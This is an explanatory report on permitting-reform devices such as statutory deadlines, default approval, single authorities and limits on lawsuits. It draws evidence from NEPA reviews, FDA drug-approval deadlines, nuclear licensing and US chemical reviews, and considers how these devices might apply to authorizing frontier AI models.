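# Permitting-reform tools and public authorization of advanced AI: deadlines, default approval, single authorities and limits on lawsuits

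## How does a consent procedure turn into a veto, and what have reformers proposed?

A consent procedure is a legal process in which a public body, or the public itself, must agree before an activity may go ahead. Examples include building permits, drug approvals, nuclear licences and local votes on waste sites. The applicant seeks permission, called an authorization, and any objectors oppose it. Most of these procedures start from default refusal, meaning the activity stays forbidden until the authority approves it, however long that takes.

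Under default refusal, a project cannot go ahead until the authority approves it. While the application is pending, the applicant is therefore no better off than if it had been refused, yet no official has signed a refusal, given reasons for one or had to defend it. Governments have met this problem with medicines, chemicals, phone masts, roads and genetically modified crops. Attempts to fix it are called permitting reform, and much of the writing on the subject is American and concerns infrastructure.

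### Blocking without refusing

Delay is the simplest way for a project to end without a decision. The applicant keeps paying staff and interest during the review and may eventually give up. Some of the delay is useful, since a reviewer who asks for another study may need it, but some is unnecessary. When Iowa's environmental agency mapped its process for air permits, staff cut the steps from 23 to 7 and the hand-offs from 18 to 4, and the wait for certain permits fell from 62 days to six, according to *Laboratories of Bureaucracy*, a survey of state reforms by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation. Applicants also cause some of the delay by filing incomplete papers. Virginia's public tracking site shows whether each permit is waiting for the applicant or the government.

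A project may also need many separate approvals. Each is a veto point, a stage at which one actor can stop or indefinitely delay a decision that others support. If eight bodies must all agree, and each independently agrees 90 percent of the time, the chance that all eight agree is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent. The project therefore fails more often than it passes, even though each body would probably approve it. For the overall chance to reach 90 percent, each body would have to agree almost 99 percent of the time.

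This kind of arithmetic became well known through *Implementation*, a 1973 book by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. They studied a federal project to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California, by building a hangar and a terminal. The project had money, local actors seemed to favour it and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to the number of approvals and clearances required. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, a review essay on the book, calls its story gripping but observes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to the case afterwards.

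The calculation's weak spot is its assumption that the eight bodies decide independently. If they all look at the same evidence and object to the same tenth of projects, 90 percent of projects pass and seven of the bodies are redundant. If each objects to a different tenth, only 20 percent pass. Something close to that can happen when the change that satisfies one agency is unacceptable to another. Applicants can also come back. If each body takes a second, independent look with the same odds, each will eventually agree 99 percent of the time, which raises the overall figure to 92 percent. Second looks take time, so in practice a long chain of approvals may delay projects and only rarely stop them. Officials also bargain, bundle several clearances into one deal, and go along once others have signed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the Pressman–Wildavsky model and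 concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case. The 43 percent is best read as a warning about how fast small chances of refusal accumulate, not as an estimate of how often real projects fail.

Lawsuits can block a project that has already won its approvals. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. In the United States, a judge who finds that an agency broke the procedural rules will ordinarily cancel the approval, but may instead leave it in place while the agency fixes the error. Where no specific statute sets a limit, objectors generally have six years to sue, according to *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, a 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Even a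 suit that fails can harm a project. Mortimer argues that six years of exposure to lawsuits discourages investors and raises costs, in *Bureaucracy Blocks Green Progress*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute that urges Democrats to take up permitting reform.

### What NEPA requires

Most of the American debate grew out of one statute, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement. Granting a permit often counts as such an action. The statement must detail the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harm and the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency must also consult other agencies with relevant expertise and invite public comment. It can write a shorter environmental assessment if significant effects are unlikely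 or their significance is unknown. For types of action that normally have no significant effect, it can rely on a categorical exclusion and write neither document. NEPA does not require a particular decision. In the Supreme Court's words, it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action," so an agency may describe serious damage and still approve the project.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) doesn't forbid any project, but critics argue that it can work as a veto because of what agencies do to avoid losing in court. In The New Atlantis' *We Don't Need This Much Permitting* (2024), Michael Catanzaro reports that most impact statements were under 15 pages shortly after the law passed, and that by 2020 the average statement was over 600 pages, before appendices, and took about four and a half years. He attributes the growth to officials trying to make their documents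 "litigation-proof". A majority of the Supreme Court took a similar view in 2025, calling NEPA a "blunt and haphazard tool" in the hands of project opponents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen*.

NEPA places little burden on routine federal actions but a heavy one on large, contested projects. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of federal actions subject to the law at more than 100,000 a year. Historically, some 95 percent or more have gone through on categorical exclusions, 1 percent or less have needed a full impact statement, and fewer than 1 percent have ended in litigation. But a Stanford study that Catanzaro cites examined several hundred major transport and energy projects from the 2010s and found that objectors had sued over more than a quarter of them before development began. A licence for an advanced AI model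 would presumably belong with the large, contested projects.

Congress has since tried to tighten the process with amendments in 2023 that gave agencies two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, capped the main text of an impact statement at 150 pages (300 for extraordinarily complex cases), and told agencies working on the same project to produce one document where practicable. In April 2025 the White House council that oversees NEPA withdrew its government-wide rules, leaving each agency to write its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026) points to many instances in which the review led an agency to change a project in ways that benefited people living nearby. A reform that shortens the paperwork may lose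 some of those improvements as it cuts waste.

### Vetocracy and the abundance writers

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the wider condition "vetocracy". In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he argued that American checks and balances let too many actors block decisions, which makes it extremely hard to decide collectively on the basis of electoral majorities. He compared the United States with Britain, where the government drafts a budget and the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects it in a single vote within a week or two. In Washington the budget spends months in committees, and legislators can extract concessions in each one.

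Fukuyama's administrative example, also from Oakland, is a harbour project that combines all the kinds of blocking described above. In the 1970s the port planned to dredge for a new generation of container ships. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal wildlife and fisheries agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and their Californian counterparts. Objectors then challenged one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud, and the Environmental Protection Agency became passive in response to the lawsuits. A final plan emerged in 1994, at many times the original cost. Fukuyama did not conclude that the government should stop regulating, and regarded environmental protection as an end that private markets would not secure unaided. He objected to a spiral in which distrust of officials leads to more legal checks, which make officials slower and less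 effective, and their poor performance breeds more distrust.

Later writers have applied the word "vetocracy" to permits rather than constitutions. Rinehart's *Eight Pathways to Overcome Vetocracy and Unlock Abundance* (2025), a short piece for the American Enterprise Institute, uses it to mean slow routine processes, overlapping jurisdictions, and political actors who use the permitting system to hold up development. The "abundance" in that title is the name of a loose movement around *Abundance* (2025), a book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. The book argues that American liberals, anxious to stop government from doing harm, built up so many rules that government can no longer deliver what liberals want. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* (2025) traces this to progressives' shift from trusting strong public institutions to fearing concentrated power, which left nobody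 able to settle a dispute.

The legal argument behind much of this is older. In *The Procedure Fetish*, law professor Bagley (2019) defines proceduralism as all the formal legal obstacles that an agency must get past to complete an action. Lawyers usually defend these obstacles by arguing that they make the power of unelected officials legitimate and keep special interests from capturing an agency. Bagley considers both claims overstated and holds that procedure can worsen the problems it is supposed to cure. A Niskanen Center essay names Klein among the abundance liberals who have embraced this argument.

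Bagley's most useful point for other fields is that procedure is never neutral. Strict judicial review helps whoever has most to lose from government action. Republicans in Congress proposed requiring formal hearings with cross-examination, among other steps, for major new regulations. These steps would have slowed regulators, and Bagley reads that as their purpose. Bagley accepts that procedure plays some part in legitimacy, and notes that Congress and the president can still rein in an agency that has few procedural duties. How reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts Congress and the president.

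### The four devices

Reformers have drawn on four main legal devices, which aim at different kinds of blocking.

**Statutory deadlines.** A statutory deadline, or shot clock, is a legal time limit on a public decision, meant to reduce delay. Its effect depends largely on what happens when time runs out. Under NEPA, an agency that cannot finish in time may extend its own deadline after consulting the applicant. If it simply fails to act, the project sponsor can ask a court to set a new date, normally no more than 90 days away. Some states refund the application fee instead. Michigan's 2018 law set the refund for a late decision at 15 percent of the fee or the first recurring charge, and the governor later ordered full refunds when agencies miss their new benchmark times.

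Under **default approval**, also called deemed or tacit approval, an application counts as granted if the authority has not decided by the deadline. This also targets delay, and much more forcefully, because it reverses default refusal, so an authority that misses the deadline loses its chance to decide. Catanzaro would give agencies 90 days to review an application and let construction begin on day 91 unless something extraordinary, such as fraud, had come to light. Officials would then spend their time on audits and enforcement. The proposal separates permission from compliance, so the builder must still meet every environmental standard but shows this in operation rather than on paper beforehand. That assumes officials can catch and correct violations after work has started.

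**A single authority.** One body makes the decision that several would otherwise each make. This reduces the number of approvals needed, so the example above would have one factor of 0.9 instead of eight. Mortimer calls the idea a "single front door", with one timetable, simultaneous reviews and one final decision. Governments more often choose a weaker version, in which a lead agency coordinates the others. Under NEPA, the lead agency draws up a schedule and can notify an agency that falls behind and ask it to catch up. This coordination can shorten the wait by running reviews side by side, but it doesn't remove any veto points.

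**Limits on litigation** would make it harder to block a project after it has been approved, and the proposals vary widely in how much they restrict. Mortimer would cut the time for suing over major federal permits from six years to 150 days, but every objector could still sue within that time. Catanzaro would allow suits only from people, such as landowners, who can show that a project will do them irreparable economic harm. This would prevent most environmental groups from suing at all.

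Most of these devices can speed up a refusal as well as an approval, though reformers generally present them as ways to get things built. An authority can meet a deadline by refusing the application. A single authority can reject a project for good, whereas an applicant facing eight bodies might have kept bargaining. A short time limit for lawsuits protects refusals from challenges by applicants as well as approvals from challenges by objectors, if lawmakers write it to cover both. Default approval is the exception, because it treats an authority's silence as approval.

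### What there would be to authorize in AI

Applying any of this to advanced AI first requires deciding which activities need permission. The rules would likely cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Laws often define them by the amount of computing power used in training. A developer might need authorization to train such a model, to use it internally, or to release it, and the available evidence differs at each stage. Before training, there is no model to test, so an authority would have to judge the developer's plans, forecasts and security. At the internal-use stage, the model exists and may already be dangerous, but outsiders know little about it. Before release, the authority can test the model itself.

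It is also unsettled whether a specialist regulator, a minister, a legislature or the voters would decide. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department already evaluates AI models, but a law could give the job of authorizing them to a different institution. Current proposals in Congress would put a new regulator in the same department. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from 2025, would prohibit the most advanced systems until there is both strong public support and scientific agreement on safety.

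These choices determine how many veto points there are. Three stages with three bodies at each would make nine, one more than in the worked example. The choices also determine who gains from delay. A slow authority holds up a model's release if the developer must wait for approval, but not if the developer may go ahead unless a regulator steps in.

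## Do statutory deadlines make agencies decide, and do the decisions get worse?

U.S. federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023), an article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Congress keeps setting them, sometimes many in one law. A 1984 hazardous-waste statute gave the Environmental Protection Agency at least 44.

Most research on how politicians control agencies concerns appointments, budgets and required procedures. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) examines control over when an agency acts, which scholars had largely overlooked. An agency can shape policy by waiting. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, complained that it was slow, not that it refused too many drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*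 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. A law that sets only the target leaves the agency about as free to wait as before.

Lawmakers also have to choose the time limit before they know how hard the cases will be. Carpenter and colleagues compare them to a university dean who limits professors to 30 minutes for grading a term paper. The limit changes nothing for professors who used to spend 15 minutes, but those who used to spend an hour will finish sooner and may give students worse feedback.

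### How the clock starts, stops and runs out

A deadline normally starts to run once the agency has a complete application, and the agency usually judges whether it is complete. The FDA has 60 days to send back an application that it considers too incomplete to review. Since 2012, its ten-month review period for wholly new drugs has started only after those 60 days, so a company that files in January can expect an answer the following January. Under NEPA, the two years for an impact statement run from the earliest of three events: the agency decides that the project needs a statement, tells the applicant that the application is complete, or publishes a notice that it intends to prepare a statement. The agency has a good deal of control over all three. For example, it can ask for another season of wildlife surveys before any of them occurs, and those months will not count toward the two years.

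Applicants also do more of the work before the official review starts, by meeting with officials for months before they file. This can be good practice because it produces better applications, but official review times that start at acceptance don't include those months.

Many deadlines also let the agency stop the clock, usually while the applicant supplies missing information. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to review an ordinary drug application, not counting time the company spends answering questions. A reviewer who is running late can therefore gain time by asking another question, and the company may not mind, since it would usually rather wait than be refused. Agencies can also extend some deadlines. The FDA can add three months if a company submits a major amendment during the review, and agencies doing NEPA reviews can give themselves more time. Applicants tend to accept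 these extensions too, since objecting risks annoying the officials who will write the decision.

An agency can also meet a deadline by rejecting an application. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA rejects a drug just before its deadline, the rejection often returns the work to the company, at little risk to the agency's reputation. The company then answers the criticisms and resubmits, and the agency gets a new deadline. An agency can therefore meet every deadline while applicants wait longer for a final answer.

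The consequences of missing a deadline vary widely, and sometimes there are none. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years, or four with an extension, to decide on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, and the commission overran that limit by more than a decade.

Elsewhere the applicant can go to court. Federal judges can compel an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but such suits are very hard to win, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students. Judges are reluctant to rearrange an agency's priorities, though they are more willing to step in where a statute sets a specific deadline for a particular action. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order giving the Department of Energy two years to move at least one ton of plutonium out of South Carolina, a case that Mastrodimos cites. But a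 permit applicant has to sue the officials whose approval it needs, and a judge will ordinarily order the agency only to decide, not to approve.

A late agency may also lose money, as with Michigan's fee refunds and, on a much larger scale, the FDA's user fees. The harshest consequence for missing a deadline is default approval.

A heavier penalty should produce more decisions on time, but also more careless ones. Carpenter and colleagues explain why. Everyone can see at once that an agency is late, and a budget cut is certain and quick, while the damage from a bad approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear. Officials under pressure will therefore tend to protect themselves against missing deadlines more than against making bad approvals.

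### Drug reviews: fees, staff and speed

The FDA is the best place to test this, because it went from having no effective time limit to having one tied to its funding, and because harm from unsafe drugs eventually shows up in records. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency committed to act on nine out of ten applications within 12 months, which Congress and the agency cut to ten months from 1997. The goal was six months for "priority" drugs, those that promised a significant improvement or treated a disease with no satisfactory therapy.

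KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet these dates. The agency was still under pressure to meet them, because Congress has to renew the fee programme periodically and tens of millions of dollars for staff depended on the agency's performance. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews.

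The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, KFF Health News reports. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new products that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The median time from first submission to approval was 26.6 months before the 1992 Act and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012. Meanwhile, the number of new products approved each year rose from about 23 to 45.

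The deadline can't explain all of this, because more money and staff came with it. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Congress and the agency also created several faster routes to approval. About half of new products used at least one expedited route or special designation before 1992 and over the next two decades, but the share rose to 74 percent after 2012. Some of those routes accept weaker evidence than a conventional application would need, which by itself could shorten the path to approval.

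The monthly timing of approvals gives better evidence of the deadline's effect. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month, controlling for the number of staff at the drug centre and for the largest companies. Before the Act, approvals did not bunch in the sixth month. Once priority drugs had a six-month goal, their chance of approval in month six was eight times that in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 while the goal was 12 months. When the goal changed to ten months, the bunching moved to month ten, and the new goal is the only obvious explanation.

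The drop after each deadline reflects less well on the system. Once a drug had missed its date, it could no longer help the FDA reach its 90 percent target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry. A penalty that grew with each week of delay would have kept up the pressure.

The drug record clearly shows that deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. Deadlines and a large, continuing increase in reviewers together probably helped the agency decide sooner overall, but no one has observed what the same deadlines would have done without the fees that paid for the added reviewers. For anyone designing an authorization process for frontier models, copying the fees is at least as important as copying the deadlines.

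### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

"Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems", published by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before their deadlines with similar drugs that it approved at other times. The odds that the maker or the FDA later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline group (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind that a drug label can carry, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The odds that the manufacturer discontinued one or more forms of the drug, which may not reflect a safety problem, were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). The intervals are wide because these events are rare.

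The FDA objected immediately. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the figures, and its own records showed no statistically significant difference in safety. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug centre, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's data, only 88 of 314 drugs (28 percent) were approved then, so the two sides may have classified the drugs differently as well as disagreeing about which ones later proved unsafe.

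Carpenter published corrected numbers a few months later, along with the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* quotes him admitting to "four or five" missed black-box warnings and saying that the FDA's own records had missed many too. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* also reports his result with the data extended to 2007. The odds ratios below are rough calculations from the rounded percentages.

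| Version of the data | Near-deadline drugs with a withdrawal or black-box warning | Other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2008 | 14% | 3% | about 5 |
| Corrected, drugs approved 1993–2005 | 15% | 5% | about 3 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | about 2 |

The gap remained after each revision, but it shrank. Fifteen percent of 88 drugs is about 13, and 5 percent of 226 is about 11, so the corrected comparison rested on only about two dozen drugs, few enough that a dispute over four or five warnings matters.

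The larger follow-up in 2012 covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the novelty of the treatment and priority status. For near-deadline drugs, the odds ratio was 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Both results are statistically significant, but the standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, so the size of each effect is very uncertain. These drugs also had more safety alerts. The result for discontinued forms was significant in the original study but not in the follow-up.

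In another rebuttal, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis contained several clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study in 2008, was defending his agency's record and Carpenter was defending his own finding, but that doesn't settle which regressions are better.

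Other researchers have since found a similar pattern. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed about 220 new drugs, approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to a BMJ blog's summary, they counted 123 safety events affecting about a third of the drugs. These included 61 black-box warnings and three withdrawals. The FDA had approved 52 of the drugs within 60 days of their deadlines, and these had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the rest (95 percent interval, 1.19 to 3.05). But a quick review was not in itself associated with more safety events, since drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as others.

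That last result fits an explanation of the whole pattern in which the deadline did not make decisions worse. In this explanation, reviewers approve the easy drugs early and argue about the difficult ones until the deadline, and the difficult drugs would have caused more problems later even with another year of review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs with others that had similar recorded characteristics, and by comparing them with drugs at the same stage of review before the Act. Both comparisons supported their conclusion, but matching can adjust only for what is in the data, which do not include reviewers' private doubts about a drug.

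Evidence from inside the FDA makes it more plausible that reviewers rushed. In a 2003 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and described a rush to finalise drug labels at the end of the review. A label sets out the dose, the warnings and which patients should not take the drug, so a hurried label can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees before approving a drug after the deadlines came in. Consultation seemed rarer still for drugs in the deadline window, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

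Officials may rush even without a statutory deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for about 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also jumped at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. None of these dates is an official deadline, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are trying to finish pending work before these dates, especially since the December surge was larger in years when they had approved few drugs in earlier months.

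Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. Companies did not seem to be timing their applications for December, and the December drugs were no more novel than the others. The main weakness of this evidence is that widely used drugs generate more reports of harm because more people take them, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

Abolishing statutory deadlines wouldn't end rushed decisions if regulators hurry before holidays anyway. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly through the year, or placing some drugs from the busiest periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. A holding tank would suit any regulator that has to meet a deadline but can delay when its approval takes effect.

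The FDA's near-deadline approvals probably carried somewhat more risk, but how much of that the deadlines caused is still disputed. Even a proven increase in risk would not show that the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit may have been positive. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues say that some laxity could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious, although that would be a poor reason to be lax only in December.

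### Environmental reviews since 2023

The NEPA deadlines came with weaker penalties and less certain resources. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) explains that the two-year and one-year limits Congress enacted in 2023 had already been in White House regulations since 2020. Congress added the applicant's right to go to court. Comparing reviews from before and after 2023 therefore doesn't measure the effect of introducing deadlines.

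The new limit for impact statements was ambitious. It was less than half the average time, which had grown by about a year since the late 1990s. In an official count of statements from 2010 to 2018, the median was three and a half years, and only a quarter took less than about 2.2 years. To meet the limit, agencies would have to finish statements routinely as quickly as they had finished their fastest ones. The limit for the shorter assessments may have a larger total effect, since each year in the 2010s agencies prepared around 9,300 assessments and only 142 final impact statements.

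Any improvement since then has several possible causes. In 2022 Congress gave agencies roughly a billion dollars for environmental reviews, much of it for staff. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on NEPA, and the White House withdrew its government-wide NEPA rules. Agencies can also speed up a project's review by preparing an environmental assessment where they would once have written a full environmental impact statement. If they do this with the simpler projects, the average time for the remaining statements could rise even as reviews get faster overall.

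The page limits are even easier to work around, because they exclude appendices. Liscow puts today's average impact statement at around 1,700 pages with appendices, up from 400 in the late 1970s. Catanzaro's figure without appendices is just over 600 pages, so well over half of a typical statement was probably already in appendices, which Congress did not cap.

The 2023 deadlines also did not change what a court might demand of the finished document. Liscow reports that, before any appeals, the median lawsuit takes 18 months if it fails completely and two and a half years if it succeeds on at least one point. Suppose a review takes four years and survives a challenge. The project waits five and a half years. If the agency instead finishes in two years but loses in court, four and a half years have passed and it still has to repair the review. If the repairs take more than a year, the project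 waits longer than it would have with the slower review. This is why officials who fear a lawsuit may choose to miss the deadline, and why Liscow pairs time limits with changes to the standard that judges apply.

### Eighteen months for a reactor

The most aggressive recent American deadlines are for nuclear reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directed the commission to write rules requiring a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. These deadlines were to replace nonbinding schedules, and only a failure by the applicant could pause them.

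To penalize slow reviews, the order called for a fixed cap on the fees the commission can recover from an applicant. The commission charges by the hour for its reviewers' time, so under the old arrangement the applicant paid the whole cost of a slow review. Under the cap, the commission has to pay for any further work from other funds. This is closer to the FDA's incentive than to NEPA's, but the cap adds no money for reviewers.

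An early case shows that the measured length of a review depends on which start and end dates are used. TerraPower applied in March 2024 for permission to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The commission's staff accepted the application that May and completed their safety evaluation in December 2025. That took about 18 months from acceptance, compared with the 27 they had planned, or 20 months from filing. The commissioners themselves still had to vote, and the company would need a separate licence to operate the reactor. The 18-month rule can explain only part of the gain, because more than half of the review took place before Trump signed the order, and Congress had already passed a law in 2024 telling the commission to work faster.

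The order also called for staff cuts at the commission as part of a reorganisation, although it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. It directed the commission to reconsider the cautious model of radiation risk on which its exposure limits are based. It reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews the staff's safety work, to the minimum that the law requires. At the FDA, consultation with outside advisers became less common after the deadlines took effect, whereas the president ordered the nuclear commission's deadline and the smaller advisory role in the same document.

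## What happens when an authority's silence counts as approval?

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission misses its 18-month deadline, it loses some fee income, but the company still cannot build its reactor without a licence. Under default approval, the commission would also lose its power to decide on the application, and the company could start building.

Silence can have other legal meanings. French administrative law long treated two months of silence as a refusal, which at least gave the applicant a decision to challenge in court. A 2013 law reversed the general rule, so silence now means acceptance, with many exceptions. In England, if a local council does not decide a planning application in time (usually eight weeks, or 13 for a major development), the developer can appeal to a national inspectorate, which then decides instead. This is an example of escalation, in which an undecided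 application goes to a higher or different decision-maker.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute describes several of these rules in American states. In 2023, Arizona made approval automatic for many local building and land-use permits if the authority does not decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. New York does something similar for large energy projects. Under a 2024 Tennessee law, developers can hire certified outside reviewers, and if local officials do not respond within ten business days, the developer can seek approval from the state. Until the governor abolished it in 2024, Michigan had a panel of technical experts whose recommendation on a disputed permit could become binding if the agency's leaders did not act in time. Under NEPA, the federal environmental review law, a late review remains undecided, but the project sponsor can ask a court to set a new deadline.

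| If silence means | An overloaded authority | A cautious official | An applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Can leave the file in the pile at little cost | Avoids both a bad approval and an explicit refusal | Pays for the delay, so tends to supply whatever the authority asks for |
| Approval | Has to pick out the riskiest files and let others go | Refuses on the last day or asks for more time | Gains from a slow review, and sometimes from sending thin information |
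| Escalation | Loses its hardest cases, and may be glad to | Can avoid an unpopular decision by waiting | Waits out the first body if the second looks friendlier |
| A right to sue | Works first on files whose applicants have lawyers | Can wait for a judge's order and act under its cover | Must sue the body whose goodwill it needs |

Default approval makes it very important that an authority can pick out the riskiest applications for review. Suppose 100 applications arrive, five of them are dangerous, and the staff can fully review 40 before the deadline. If they choose the 40 at random, an average of three dangerous projects will go ahead unreviewed. If a quick first look puts four of the five dangerous applications among the 40, only one will. Under default refusal, no project goes ahead unreviewed, but 60 applicants wait, nearly all of them with harmless projects.

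An official who reaches the last day with an unfinished file also has reason not to let it be approved by default, because if something later goes wrong, there will be a record that nobody finished checking. As with other deadlines, the official can refuse the application or get the applicant to agree to an extension. Default approval can therefore turn back into an open-ended review with the consent of both sides. How often this happens depends on how easily the authority can refuse. Many applications will be approved by default if the authority needs solid evidence of harm to refuse them, but if it can refuse for lack of information, most of those approved by default will be ones the staff were content to approve.

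### New chemicals before 2016

For four decades, the United States approved new industrial chemicals by default. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. The company could start production 90 days later unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and acted against it.

The 1976 law made it hard for EPA to restrict a new chemical, so a lack of data about the chemical usually favoured the company. The company had to report what it knew or could reasonably find out about the chemical's effects, but it did not have to run safety tests first. If EPA wanted to restrict the chemical until someone produced better data, it had to propose an order at least 45 days before the 90-day review period ended, which left only about half the period to build a case. If the company then objected, EPA had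 to ask a court for an injunction.

Before 2016, EPA made formal determinations on only about 20 percent of submissions, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran EPA's chemicals office, said at a March 2026 hearing that the chemicals in the other 80 percent entered commerce without a formal safety review (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Sometimes officials were reasonably confident that a chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90 days ran out before they could act.

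Freedhoff did not say how many chemicals fell into each group. If most were in the first, staff were looking briefly at low-risk chemicals and moving on, as the designers of a default-approval system would hope. If most were in the second, the country had a review system largely in name. The 80 percent figure does not show which was the case, or how many of these chemicals turned out to be harmful.

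### New chemicals since 2016

Congress reversed the default in 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. The current U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires EPA to reach one of three conclusions about each new chemical. If EPA finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it must act to protect people and the environment. If it lacks enough information, or finds that the chemical may present such a risk, it must issue an order that bans or limits production. The company can start production without restrictions only if EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The deadline is still 90 days, and EPA can add up to 90 more for good cause.

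The agency has rarely met that deadline. GAO found that in the full years from 2017 to 2021, it completed between 3 and 14 percent of its reviews of ordinary new chemicals within 90 days, and in the first months of 2022 it completed none that quickly. Over the whole period, between 53 and 90 percent of each year's completed reviews took more than 180 days. The 66 percent on-time rate for the second half of 2016 is not a useful comparison, because it covered only the 192 days from late June and slow reviews had almost no time to finish and be counted. On-time rates from before the reform would not be comparable either, because at that time a review that ran past the deadline ended in permission.

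EPA nevertheless says it missed almost no deadlines. Its regulations let a company suspend the 90-day period, and officials told GAO that they had obtained suspensions in almost every late case. When EPA checked, it found only 22 reviews that appeared to have run over without a suspension, probably because of data-entry errors. Of those, 20 were late by a week or less. EPA had formally extended a review only once, after a government shutdown. To do so, it must publish its reasons, and anyone affected can challenge the extension in court. A suspension needs only the company's agreement, and a company that refuses risks a restrictive order based on insufficient information.

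Suspending the review period also weakens the financial penalty for lateness. If EPA has not decided by the end of the period, it must refund the company's fee and still make a decision. But no refund is due while the period is suspended. EPA can also keep the fee by certifying that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the process.

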